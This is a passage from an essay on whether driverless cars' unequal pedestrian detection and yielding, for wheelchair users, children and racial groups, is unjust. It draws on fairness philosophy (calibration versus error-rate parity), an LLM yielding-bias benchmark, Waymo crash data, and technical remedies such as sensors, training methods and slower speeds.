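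Kauppinen's account doesn't hold a pedestrian responsible when she goes out voluntarily, knowing that cars detect her badly, because her only way to avoid the danger may be to stay at home, which is unreasonable to expect. That answer could change if carmakers sold cheap beacons that made people easier to detect. Going out without one would then look more like a choice, although people would still need beacons only because the detector was weak.

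Kauppinen doubts that a car could apply his distinctions, because it would have to recognise whether someone was reckless, lost or running from an attacker. He sees this as a reason to limit driverless cars where they often interact with people. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that their planner can't make such judgements either. Its test for rule-breaking would treat the students and the marathon runners alike. Late detection could also mislead a planner, because a child who has been walking steadily towards the road may appear in the data only when she is already in it, as if she had suddenly run out. A planner that gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger should therefore not do so when it has only just started tracking them.

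### Detecting someone and not stopping

A car can also detect someone correctly and still fail to give way. Human drivers yield to some pedestrians more readily than others. In a US study by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. People who wait longer may become impatient and cross through more dangerous gaps in traffic.

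Some researchers now use general-purpose language models to make driving decisions. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *FairYield*, a benchmark that tests whether such models give way to pedestrians unequally. The team started with 23,812 driving images, each with one labelled pedestrian.

To test models that read only text, the researchers selected images in which the pedestrian was close to the car and about to cross. They had another model describe each scene, removed any mention of the pedestrian's gender and kept 3,157 descriptions. They then added a characteristic such as "blind", "elderly" or "Muslim" to otherwise identical descriptions and asked the text-only models whether the car should stop. Any systematic difference in the answers must come from the added words.

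Qwen-3's stopping rate varied most. Its median across all groups was about 70%, but it stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. It stopped for 61% of those described as female and for 92% when the description didn't mention gender. Llama-3.1 stopped for at least 99.6% of pedestrians in every disability group except the paralysed, for whom it stopped 95% of the time. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and its few significant differences were tiny, such as half a percentage point between religions.

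The 10% figure may partly reflect an odd test sentence. A model could take "paralysed" to mean that the person can't step into the road, even though the scene describes someone about to cross. That mistake would still be dangerous in a car, but it would be different from assigning the person less value.

Yoldas and colleagues used another test for models that read images, because no collection of photographs shows the same scene with only the pedestrian's identity changed. They first asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car would have to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked it whether the car should stop, and separately asked it to guess the pedestrian's characteristics. A consistent model would always say that the car should stop, but the four models' median stopping rates were 1%, 8%, 15% and 30%.

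The direction of the differences between groups varied. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of people it classified as having fair skin and for none it classified as having very dark skin. SPHINX stopped for 20% of people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white. The researchers acknowledge that this test is weaker than the one with text, because a model's classification of a person may depend on the street or the light, which could also affect whether it stops.

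All the models were old by late 2026. Apart from GPT-4o, they were also small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, partly because a car may have to run its model on board. None was a complete driving system. The rates therefore don't predict how often any car on the road will give way, but they show that a model can treat pedestrians unequally even when nothing is wrong with its view of them.

Such a difference adds to any gap in detection. Suppose a car detects 85% of wheelchair users in time and gives way to 85% of those it detects, while both figures are 95% for other pedestrians. Overall, it then gives way to about 72% of wheelchair users and 90% of other pedestrians. This is a gap of 18 percentage points, but an audit of the detector alone would find a gap of only 10.

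## Judging when unequal error rates are unjust

A car that detects wheelchair users less often than other pedestrians, or gives way to them less readily, treats them worse. Philosophers have debated whether this kind of unequal treatment is also unjust, mainly by discussing COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be rearrested.

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) describes how the dispute began. The news organisation ProPublica checked the tool's scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counted any score of 5 or more out of 10 as high risk. Among defendants the police did not rearrest, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a high-risk score. Among those the police did rearrest, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk score. ProPublica called the tool biased. Its makers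 replied, also with correct figures, that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races.

### Why the two standards conflict

ProPublica applied *error-rate parity*, which requires equal miss rates or equal false-alarm rates between groups. The tool's makers applied *calibration* within each group. In prediction, a miss is someone with the predicted property whom the tool doesn't flag, and a false alarm is someone it flags wrongly. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the property.

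Suppose a tool gives everyone a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, flags everyone who gets 0.8, and is calibrated for both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People scored 0.8 | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, people with the property | 40 | 16 |
| People scored 0.2 | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, people with the property | 10 | 16 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Miss rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 16 of 32, or 50% |
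| False-alarm rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 68, or 6% |

In both groups, 80% of flagged people have the property. But people without the property are more than three times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in group 2, and people with it are more than twice as likely to be missed in group 2 as in group 1.

This is a general problem. Let p be a group's base rate, m its miss rate, and v the share of its flags that are right. Correct flags then make up p × (1 − m) of the group, and there are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the people who lack the property gives

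false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If a tool's flags are correct equally often in two groups, and it misses the same share of true cases in each, but the groups have different base rates, then their false-alarm rates must differ unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, credits Chouldechova with proving this conflict for yes-or-no predictions, and Kleinberg and colleagues with proving a similar one for scores. In both results, the only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

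### From predicting behaviour to detecting people

The conflict is weaker for a car's detector. Its false alarms are bins and signposts, which belong to no group of pedestrians, so "base rate" has to mean something like the share of candidates of a given height that are real people. Suppose this share is lower for short candidates than for tall ones. The formula still allows both heights to have the same miss rate and the same proportion of detections that are correct, provided that the car mistakes short and tall background objects for people at different rates. Nobody has a complaint about that difference in itself. In face recognition, a false match harms a person, so the conflict is not weakened in this way.

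On the road, the harder problem is that the car has too little information. In the earlier two-group example, one candidate in ten was a real person in each group, so the base rates were equal. A car that acted at the same probability for both groups still missed people in group B twice as often, because its scores separated them less clearly from the background. A company can reduce that shortage of information with better sensors or training data, but the makers of COMPAS can't change how often the police arrest people.

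The truth is also easier to establish for detection. Someone is either standing at the kerb or not, whereas a court can measure reoffending only through rearrests, which depend on where the police patrol. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes asking whether evidence would still be informative in nearby possible worlds without the relevant injustices. A predictive policing algorithm fails this test, while a camera-based system passes it. An image of a pedestrian should pass too, though injustice may still have affected which pedestrians appear in the training images.

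Finally, people who will reoffend may deserve different treatment in court from people who won't, but everyone in the road has much the same claim not to be hit. The miss rate is calculated over exactly the people who have that claim, so the case for its moral importance is stronger than the case for error rates in court.

### Fair predictions with unequal errors

Hedden argues that unequal error rates alone don't show unfairness. He imagines that each person receives a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor uses the marked chance as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In this example, the coins land heads exactly as often as their marks imply.

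| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75 and 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6 and 10 marked 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Miss rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False-alarm rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Average score of a person whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

In Hedden's example, a predictor of coin flips makes more mistakes in room B than in room A because room B's coins are closer to 50/50. But it ignores which room a coin is in, and nobody could predict the results better. Hedden concludes that the predictor is perfectly fair, although it violates every one of the eleven statistical standards he lists except calibration, even when the rooms have equal base rates.

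He admits that the case is unrealistic, but one fair predictor that violates a standard is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it. A gap might still be evidence of unfairness, and the best remedy might be to change something other than the predictor. By analogy, a city worried that a congestion charge burdens poorer drivers could keep the charge and cut their income tax.

People in room B of Hedden's coin example are more like pedestrians who happen to cross when low sun is dazzling the cameras than like wheelchair users, because the room has no effect on the coin, while a wheelchair can lower a detector's score. Hedden says a tool is unfair to people in virtue of a trait only if the trait causes or explains how the tool treats them, and a wheelchair may do so. The mark on a coin also gives all there is to know about its chance of landing heads, whereas a detector's score of 0.5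 for a child partly reflects the sensors and training images that a company chose.

Long argues against parity of false-alarm rates, and says similar arguments apply to misses. In one of his examples, a lecturer grades papers that deserve either an A or a B. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in Section 2 the numbers are reversed. The lecturer gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrong, and 20 Bs in Section 2, four of them wrong, so a B is right 80% of the time in both sections. But of the students who deserve an A, 10% in Section 1 and 40% in Section 2 get a B.

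Filbert, one of the four in Section 2, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, since the lecturer would have graded his paper the same way. If the lecturer had been slightly harsher in Section 1, giving 12 Bs of which only 75% were right, Filbert should even prefer Section 2, though its error rate of 40% would still be well above Section 1's 15%. On Long's principle, people who have no reason to prefer being in another group have no complaint of unfairness between groups.

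A wheelchair user does have such a reason, because the car would be more likely to detect her if she were crossing on foot at the same place and time. Long's argument works better when one group is out more often at night and the detector performs equally well for both groups in the dark. A night-time walker would then be no easier to detect if she belonged to the other group.

Long holds that a fair threshold for a detector reflects how bad each error is for the people it affects, so a group that suffers more from errors may need a different one. If a miss is twice as bad for wheelchair users because they can't jump clear, a general threshold of 4.8% should fall to about 2.4% for them. Long also accepts that people may object to a calibrated tool that exposes them to more error than necessary.

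### Unequal errors as a warning

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that calibration is about what to believe, while fairness is usually about what to do. In her example, a bat gets into a house and a doctor recommends rabies shots for the baby, because infection is very unlikely but would be fatal if untreated. Deciding how many false positives and false negatives to accept requires a value judgement, and Hellman asks whether a tool reflects the same judgement for every group.

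Hellman compares the ratio of false-alarm rates to miss rates. On ProPublica's figures, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if the tool gave much more weight to avoiding false alarms for white defendants than for Black defendants. Hellman acknowledges that this can mislead, because a single rule can produce different ratios when base rates differ. She treats the difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, which creates two duties.

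One response is to spend more on checking the data. The other is to hesitate before using even accurate data if doing so would extend an old injustice to a new setting. A parole board may be right that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. If it keeps them in prison longer for that reason, it harms them again because someone harmed them before. Hellman calls this *compounding injustice*. A car would do something similar if its planner gave less weight to the danger to a wheelchair user because she was in the road, when she was there only because the town had never built ramps.

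Her ratio can't be calculated for groups of pedestrians, because a car's false alarms can't be assigned to any group. The two duties she describes still apply, and an unexplained gap in miss rates is enough to trigger the first.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no independent audit of whether the products predict job performance. One video tool gave a candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. In Kentucky, risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black ones, which an audit of the scores alone wouldn't have found, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more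 than other judges did.

He accepts error rates as a warning sign but not as a constraint, and wants people to judge the whole decision-making system. This fits driving well, because the same detector is more dangerous in a faster car. However, a missed detection leads to injury more directly than a personality score affects a career. Miss rates, especially for late detection, should therefore be better evidence of harm than the statistics of hiring software are.

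### Equal chances and equal prospects

The philosopher Sune Holm defends error-rate parity using John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, perfect fairness requires that neither gets it, which would waste the kidney. Broome therefore distinguishes fairness from *goodness*, which favours satisfying claims. He recommends a lottery, which is partly fair because it gives both patients an equal chance.

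Holm applies this to algorithms. If no car can detect everyone, equal miss rates would give people with equal claims an equal chance of detection. Castro and Loi reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that a group's miss rate isn't each member's chance of being missed. Suppose a detector misses 10% of wheelchair users and 10% of other pedestrians. It might miss the other pedestrians because of passing glare, but always miss the same tenth of wheelchair users because they use an unusual type of chair. Those wheelchair users would have a far worse chance of detection than everyone else, despite the equal rates. Similarly, a detector could have equal miss rates for men and women, and for Black and white people, but still miss Black women much more often.

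Castro and Loi also point out that many algorithms always give the same output for the same input, so each person's chance of an error is in effect either zero or one. This seems to make the idea of fair chances useless. In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), Castro tries to defend the idea by asking what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. A lottery can be fair even if physics determined the result in advance, as long as nobody lost because of something irrelevant, such as having no friends at the hospital. It also matters how easily an error could have been avoided. A law school that relies on applicants' two best test scores will reject some good candidates whom it would have admitted on most other days, whereas one that relies on their parents' education would keep rejecting the same people under almost any circumstances.

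This matches the difference between random and systematic misses. It also suggests a test in which engineers replace a simulated pedestrian at a crossing with a wheelchair user, keep the place and light the same, and check whether the detector still finds the person. A group's miss rate is evidence of a problem, and this comparison helps establish the cause.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, take another route, which doesn't require equal individual chances. Their principle has three variables. J stands for whatever justifies giving people different outcomes, such as need or desert. G is a socially salient group, meaning one that affects how people treat each other in many settings. U is how much a person gains or loses. A procedure can be fair only if people with the same J have the same expected U, whatever their G:

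E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j) for all groups g and g′ and every level j.

A variation on Long's grading example shows what calibration can hide. A grader marks papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, and in both groups two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are right. But 200 of the 201 Muslims who deserve an A get one, compared with 2 of the 102 Buddhists who deserve one. Loi and colleagues object that Hedden and Long discuss only groups with no social importance, such as rooms and course sections. Loi and colleagues accept that a procedure may favour people born on even dates, but not that it may favour a religious group, even if the group's advantage came from a lasting correlation with age and had nothing to do with religion.

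If every pedestrian has the same claim to safety, J is the same for all of them, and the principle requires equal expected harm. Equal miss rates wouldn't guarantee this, since injuries also depend on exposure and frailty. The principle barely applies to someone wheeling a bicycle across a road, as Elaine Herzberg was, since such people aren't obviously a socially salient group. That seems too narrow for physical danger, because an avoidable risk gives a person grounds for complaint whether or not society recognises her group.

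Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that a model's worse performance for a systematically disadvantaged group can be grounds for moral criticism of the model, independently of its effects. Suppose a detector often fails to recognise wheelchair users, but the car always avoids them because its lidar registers an obstacle. Nobody is in greater danger, so a complaint about risk is hard to justify, but Lazar and Stone could still object to the detector. There is also a practical reason to agree with them, because when the detector fails, these pedestrians' safety depends on the lidar alone.

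In a related argument, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach claim that algorithms on their own cannot be procedurally just in a structurally unjust society, because their way of determining which cases are relevantly similar is too crude.

### Random and systematic misses

The table extends these arguments, which weren't written for car detectors, to four cases. In the last case, driverless cars make every group safer than human drivers do, but some groups gain much less than others.

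| Position | Equal random misses | Known systematic miss | Unknown systematic miss that an affordable test would reveal | Gap in a system safer for every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedden | Fair | The gap is evidence, and its cause decides | The cause decides, whether or not anyone has measured the gap | The gap alone doesn't settle it |
| Long | Fair if there is no needless error | Unfair if scores or thresholds undervalue the group's safety | Unfair on the same grounds | The same tests apply |
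| Hellman | No warning | A duty to investigate | No warning until someone measures | The warning remains |
| Holm | Fair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair, but perhaps right overall |
| Castro and Loi, with Castro's test | Fair if the misses really are random | Unfair if the lasting feature causes them | Unfair on the same grounds | Unfair, but perhaps right overall |
| Loi and colleagues | Fair if prospects are equal too | Unfair if the group is socially salient | Unfair on the same grounds | Unfair, though perhaps an improvement |
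| Lazar and Stone | No objection | Open to criticism if the group is disadvantaged | Open to the same criticism | Open to the same criticism |
| Narayanan | Depends on injuries | A reason to examine the whole system | A reason to test the whole system | Depends on outcomes and alternatives |

Everyone can accept equal random misses as a fair distribution, but a detector that misses half the people in every group also distributes its misses equally. Long's complaint about needless error applies even when miss rates are equal. If a company could cut everyone's miss rate from 5% to 2% at little cost, every pedestrian could object to the higher rate, though none could object to being treated worse than the others.

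Nearly all these writers have reason to object to a known systematic miss, but their reasons differ. Hedden would look at the cause, Long at the threshold, and Loi and colleagues at the resulting harm. Their remedies may differ too. Slowing down near a hospital could equalise prospects without changing the detector, which might satisfy Loi and colleagues but not Lazar and Stone.

When a systematic miss is unknown, it helps to ask separately whether the arrangement is unjust and whether anyone is to blame for it. For Holm and for Loi and colleagues, the arrangement is unfair even before anyone discovers the gap. Hellman's warning can't help at that stage, because a company that never records who uses a wheelchair will never see an unequal rate. Hedden gives a partial answer in a footnote, saying that where no objective chance is involved, his standards use the probabilities that a reasonable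 person familiar with the algorithm would assign. Such a person would suspect a gap if the training images contained few wheelchairs, so a company that skips an affordable test can be blamed for the continuing risk.

### Cars that are safer than human drivers

Waymo publishes the most extensive crash record for driverless cars. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The company compares its number of injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

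| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Anyone | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |

Crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 95% less common. An earlier analysis by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found similar reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The figures for human drivers cover passenger vehicles on surface streets and account for where in each city Waymo drives. They were also adjusted upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

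Rear-end crashes had the smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48%, with 88 against an expected 169. Needless braking would add to these crashes, but the totals don't show how often it did.

The benefit also varies by place. Waymo's figures show 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four markets, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two Austin results cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both may be right, but the Institute's result shows that a crash rate can be lower on average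 and still be higher in one city.

The record is strong evidence that pedestrians as a whole are safer. If we treat the human figure as exact and allow for chance in a count of seven, the reduction is probably between 85% and 97%. But the record can't establish that every group of pedestrians is safer. Suppose wheelchair users would account for 1% of the 93 expected crashes, or about one. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous to them as human drivers, there would still be a 39% chance of seeing no crashes involving wheelchair users. If two of the seven crashes had involved them, their risk would look about twice as high as with human drivers, even though the overall reduction would still be 93%.

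Suppose a driverless fleet makes every group safer. The figures below are invented yearly risks of serious injury per million people.

| | Wheelchair users | Other pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 10 |
| Driverless cars as built | 5 | 1 |
| The same cars with a better-trained detector | 2 | 1 |

The cars as built halve the risk to wheelchair users but create a fivefold inequality. None of the arguments above gives wheelchair users a reason to want the cars withdrawn, since human drivers would put them at twice the risk. Broome's distinction explains why the gap can still be unfair. Putting the cars on the road may be right because it satisfies more claims to safety, but the unequal chances remain a reason to improve the cars.

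### What makes a gap unjust

The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all should compare them with human drivers, but a particular design should be judged against other designs the company could reasonably have built. In the example, wheelchair users face a risk 3 in a million higher than they would with the better-trained detector, and this extra risk doesn't make other pedestrians any safer. Human driving isn't a neutral baseline. If human drivers already give way less readily to Black pedestrians, a driverless car could be safer than they are for everyone and still preserve the inequality.

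A gap is *avoidable* if someone could reduce it without imposing a burden that the people bearing it could reasonably reject. Avoidability seems to be the most important consideration, and it is where real detectors differ most from Hedden's coins. It should be judged for the whole vehicle, not just the detector. No training method can make a child's body return as many laser points as an adult's at the same distance, but a car can drive more slowly where children are likely to be. A company therefore can't establish that a gap is unavoidable just by showing that the detector can't do better.

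Knowledge affects blame more than it affects the complaint itself. The designers' excuse weakens as testing gets cheaper and ends when the results arrive.

The cause of a gap in error rates helps decide who should act. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, argue that whether an unequal outcome is fair depends both on its cause and on people's moral claims to the benefit. They distinguish bias introduced by the learning procedure, bias in measurement, and existing inequality in people's lives. Training a detector mostly on adults can introduce learning bias. Annotators introduce measurement bias if they leave half-hidden children unlabelled, which makes the detector look better than it is. A neighbourhood without safe crossings is an existing inequality. The carmaker can correct the first two directly. It didn't cause the third, but it can avoid making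 it worse, for instance by designing its software to expect people to cross the road in such neighbourhoods.

Pedestrians, unlike passengers, have usually not consented to the risk. A fall in overall risk benefits them, which weakens their objection to having the cars on the road. But they still haven't consented, and a benefit the company could have provided without the gap in error rates does little to justify that gap. Someone who agrees to test a prototype on a closed track for pay has consented, provided the company tells her how often the detector misses people like her.

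A gap in error rates can be more unjust when it affects people who are already disadvantaged. If the detector in a company's driverless cars misses very tall people and wheelchair users equally often, and the resulting danger is the same for both, then both have the same complaint about the extra risk. But wheelchair users can add that high kerbs and blocked pavements already restrict where they can go, and that the cars make their remaining routes more dangerous. That is a good reason to correct their gap first if the company can't correct both at once, though it doesn't justify leaving tall people at ten times the risk.

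## Reducing unequal risk without making others less safe

A company that finds its cars often fail to detect wheelchair users or children can improve the detector, make the cars drive more cautiously, or keep them out of some places. Each remedy burdens someone, though not always the company. The company could also close the gap in detection by detecting everyone else less well, but that would help nobody.

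### More examples and better labels

A team would probably start with the training data, because this requires no new hardware. A detector learns what people look like from labelled images, so adding more images of wheelchair users should raise the scores it gives real wheelchair users. The company pays for collecting and labelling the images.

Suitable images are scarce. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (Aly and ElAarag, 2026) found only one public dataset that labels children, elderly people and wheelchair users. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the audit of eight detectors described earlier, labelled far more adults than children. A team could balance a training set with the same proportions by showing the detector each child 33 times as often as each adult. This costs almost nothing, but the detector may learn to recognise those particular children instead of children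 in general.

Poor labels can undo the benefit of more images. If annotators leave out half-hidden children, the detector learns to treat such shapes as background. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) faced a similar problem in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, which studied software trained on labels that another program had extracted from radiologists' reports. In an earlier test, that program scored only 54.3% at recognising reports with no abnormality, on a measure that combines missed and false labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a radiologist label 1,200 reports by hand to check whether bad labels caused some of the performance gaps between groups.

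### More sensors and more light

Adding lidar to a camera helps if each sensor finds people the other misses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same recordings. Both detectors found 28.4% of pedestrians, the camera detector alone found another 13.7%, the lidar detector alone found another 20.8%, and neither found the remaining 37.1%.

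The camera detector alone missed 57.9% of pedestrians, and adding lidar could cut those misses by about a third. If the two detectors' misses were unrelated, both would miss only about 29% of pedestrians, so they evidently tend to miss the same people. Distance is probably one reason. Among objects of all kinds, both detectors missed 5% within 10 metres and 58% beyond 50 metres. A car also gets the full benefit only if it acts on a report from either sensor, which means it would act on the false alarms of both.

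Lidar might help adults more than children, a comparison Cao and colleagues didn't make. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that lidar detectors detected more pedestrians than camera detectors did. Their performance depended less on distance but more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes. Lidar could therefore make everyone safer and still leave some pedestrians at greater risk than others.

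Thermal cameras record body heat, so they work in the dark. *LTV-YOLO* (Jirjees, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) presents a thermal detector designed for children and other pedestrians who look small in the image. On thermal images in which half the pedestrians were children, it reached an average precision of 91%, against 84.8% for the best standard detector trained on the same images. On two public collections of thermal images of people in general, it did about as well as standard detectors of similar size on one (96.7% against 96.6%) and slightly worse on the other (98.4% against 99.3%). Designing for small pedestrians therefore made the detector little or no worse at detecting other people. But every detector in the comparison used thermal images, so the results don't show how much adding a thermal camera to an ordinary one would help.

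*Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) points out that the company has to buy the extra sensors and calibrate them together. The paper also describes a cheaper approach from earlier research, which used thermal images only during training, so the finished detector needed just an ordinary camera.

Street lighting helps human drivers as well as every car with a camera, and the city usually pays for it. Li and colleagues' comparison of day and night suggests that light matters a lot, though street lamps would presumably help less than daylight, which is far brighter. The day and night photographs also show different people, often in different streets, so a city could get better evidence by recording the same crossing before and after installing lights.

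### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a group that makes up 3% of them has little influence. Worst-group training gives extra weight to whichever group the detector currently handles worst. One method, GroupDRO, increases a group's weight exponentially with its error after each training step. Suppose adults and children start with equal weights, the error is 0.2 for adults and 0.6 for children, and each step multiplies a group's weight by *e* to the power of its error. After five steps with unchanged errors, children would have *e*², or about 7.4, times the weight of adults. Any loss of accuracy would fall on adults, because their examples would count for less.

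Zhang and colleagues tested three methods for improving the worst results on chest X-rays, with patients grouped by race, sex and age. None did better for the worst-served group than balancing the training data. This may be because large networks can learn their training images almost perfectly. The error on those images is then close to zero for every group, so it no longer shows which group will get poor results on new images. X-rays differ from street scenes, but a team should probably try balancing first, because it is simpler and did at least as well.

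### Lower thresholds and lower speeds

If better training doesn't close the gap, the company can change how the car uses its detection scores. A lower detection threshold reduces misses in every group, as in the earlier two-group example, but passengers and following traffic bear the effects of the extra false alarms.

False alarms can be very common after dark. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system that uses a camera to check obstacles reported by radar. At a threshold of 0.025, the system confirmed at least 98.8% of real obstacles in all lighting conditions. About 77% of its confirmations were correct by day, but only 27% were correct in the evening, because street lights and reflective surfaces produced extra edges in the images. New street lighting might therefore help some systems detect people but also cause more false alarms.

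Slowing down gives the detector more chances to find someone before the car has to brake. Suppose a child is standing in the car's lane, and the detector has no chance of finding her until the car is 30 metres away. The car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, and the detector processes ten images a second. The distance the car needs is

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

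| | 50 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while reacting | 6.9 m | 4.2 m |
| Braking distance | 13.8 m | 5.0 m |
| Stopping distance | 20.7 m | 9.1 m |
| Distance left in which to detect the child | 9.3 m | 20.9 m |
| Time left | 0.67 s | 2.5 s |
| Complete images in that time | 6 | 25 |

Driving 40% slower gives the detector about four times as many images, and the people who are hardest to detect benefit most. If the detector misses an adult in 10% of images, independently each time, the chance of missing him in all six images taken at the original speed is one in a million, so he hardly needs extra images. If it misses a child in 90% of images, the extra images reduce the chance of missing her every time from 53% to 7%. They don't help someone the detector misses in every image, though a slower car would at least hit that person less hard. The slower speed adds 24 seconds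 to the journey over 500 metres of road outside a school.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) supports this with real recordings. The researchers looked at moments when a car needed to brake and checked whether its first pass over the scene had found the object that mattered most. On one dataset, it had 84.8% of the time. When they doubled the car's speed in the calculation, the figure fell to 71.6%, presumably because a faster car has to react to things further away.

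The paper's remedy is to work out where a hypothetical object would change the car's plan, then examine those places more closely. This raised the two figures to 92.3% and 88.7%. Across three datasets, it also detected between 24% and 45% of the pedestrians and cyclists the first pass had missed. The method needs extra computing but doesn't require the car to drive more slowly.

### Keeping the cars away, or changing the street

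As a last resort, the company can limit where or when its cars run, for example by excluding the streets around a hospital or stopping at dusk. This protects people there from the detector's mistakes, but residents lose the service, including wheelchair users who would have used it, and human drivers, who may be more dangerous, will still use the streets. A limit makes most sense where the cars are more dangerous to some group than the traffic that would replace them, or where nobody yet knows whether they are.

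A city can also change the street. Aly and ElAarag simulated a pedestrian signal with a camera that looks for children, elderly people and disabled people on the crossing. If the camera detects someone from these groups with less than four seconds left, the signal adds three seconds, up to twice. Over 10,000 simulated crossings, the share of pedestrians still in the road when the signal ended fell from 9.1% to 2.6%. The system extended the signal in 12.1% of cycles, so it delayed drivers only slightly.

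The simulation makes an important optimistic assumption, that the detector has an independent 26% chance of missing the pedestrian in each frame. At 30 frames a second, such a detector almost never misses anyone for long. A real detector that kept missing the same wheelchair user would give her no extra time.

### Making detection equal by making it worse

Suppose a detector misses 5% of adults and 20% of wheelchair users. A company that aims only for equal miss rates can lower the 20% or raise the 5%. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common methods for making algorithms fair tend to improve results for the worse-served group and worsen them for the better-served group. They object to the worsening, which is known as levelling down.

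They give the example of software that predicts lung cancer but underestimates the risk for Black patients. Its designers can start by changing the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people for scans, and at some point the extra false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the designers can close it only by changing some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". More cancers in white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient is better off.

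Fairness software can narrow the gap between two groups partly by making predictions worse for the better-served group, because it typically searches for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate solution is to change some in each group. Raising the worse-served group all the way to the other's level would mean changing predictions that are more likely to be right. Readers of standard reports can miss the harm, because the reports often give only the gap between the groups and not the rate for each.

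Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in chest X-rays. They penalized models during training for unequal results and gradually increased the penalty. The gaps in error rates eventually disappeared, but only when the models had become much worse for every group. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, earlier research found that most fairness methods in computer vision also narrowed gaps by detecting fewer true cases in every group.

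Reducing bias does not always worsen performance. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) found that performance stayed mostly stable under methods for reducing bias, although it fell more on one dataset. On chest X-rays, however, these methods tended to reduce bias only slightly.

Levelling down can also happen outside the laboratory. To comply with a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities such as jobs. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the settlement's measure of fairness but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements.

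Equality that helps nobody is hard to accept when it means more injured pedestrians, though a strict egalitarian might still value it. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow some levelling down where resources are scarce, for example when a college can't afford to fund women's sport as generously as it has funded men's. Detection usually isn't scarce in this way, since missing more adults doesn't help a car find a child. Processing time can be scarce, and it might be fair to shift some of it from detecting adults to detecting children, but then the children would gain from the adults' loss.

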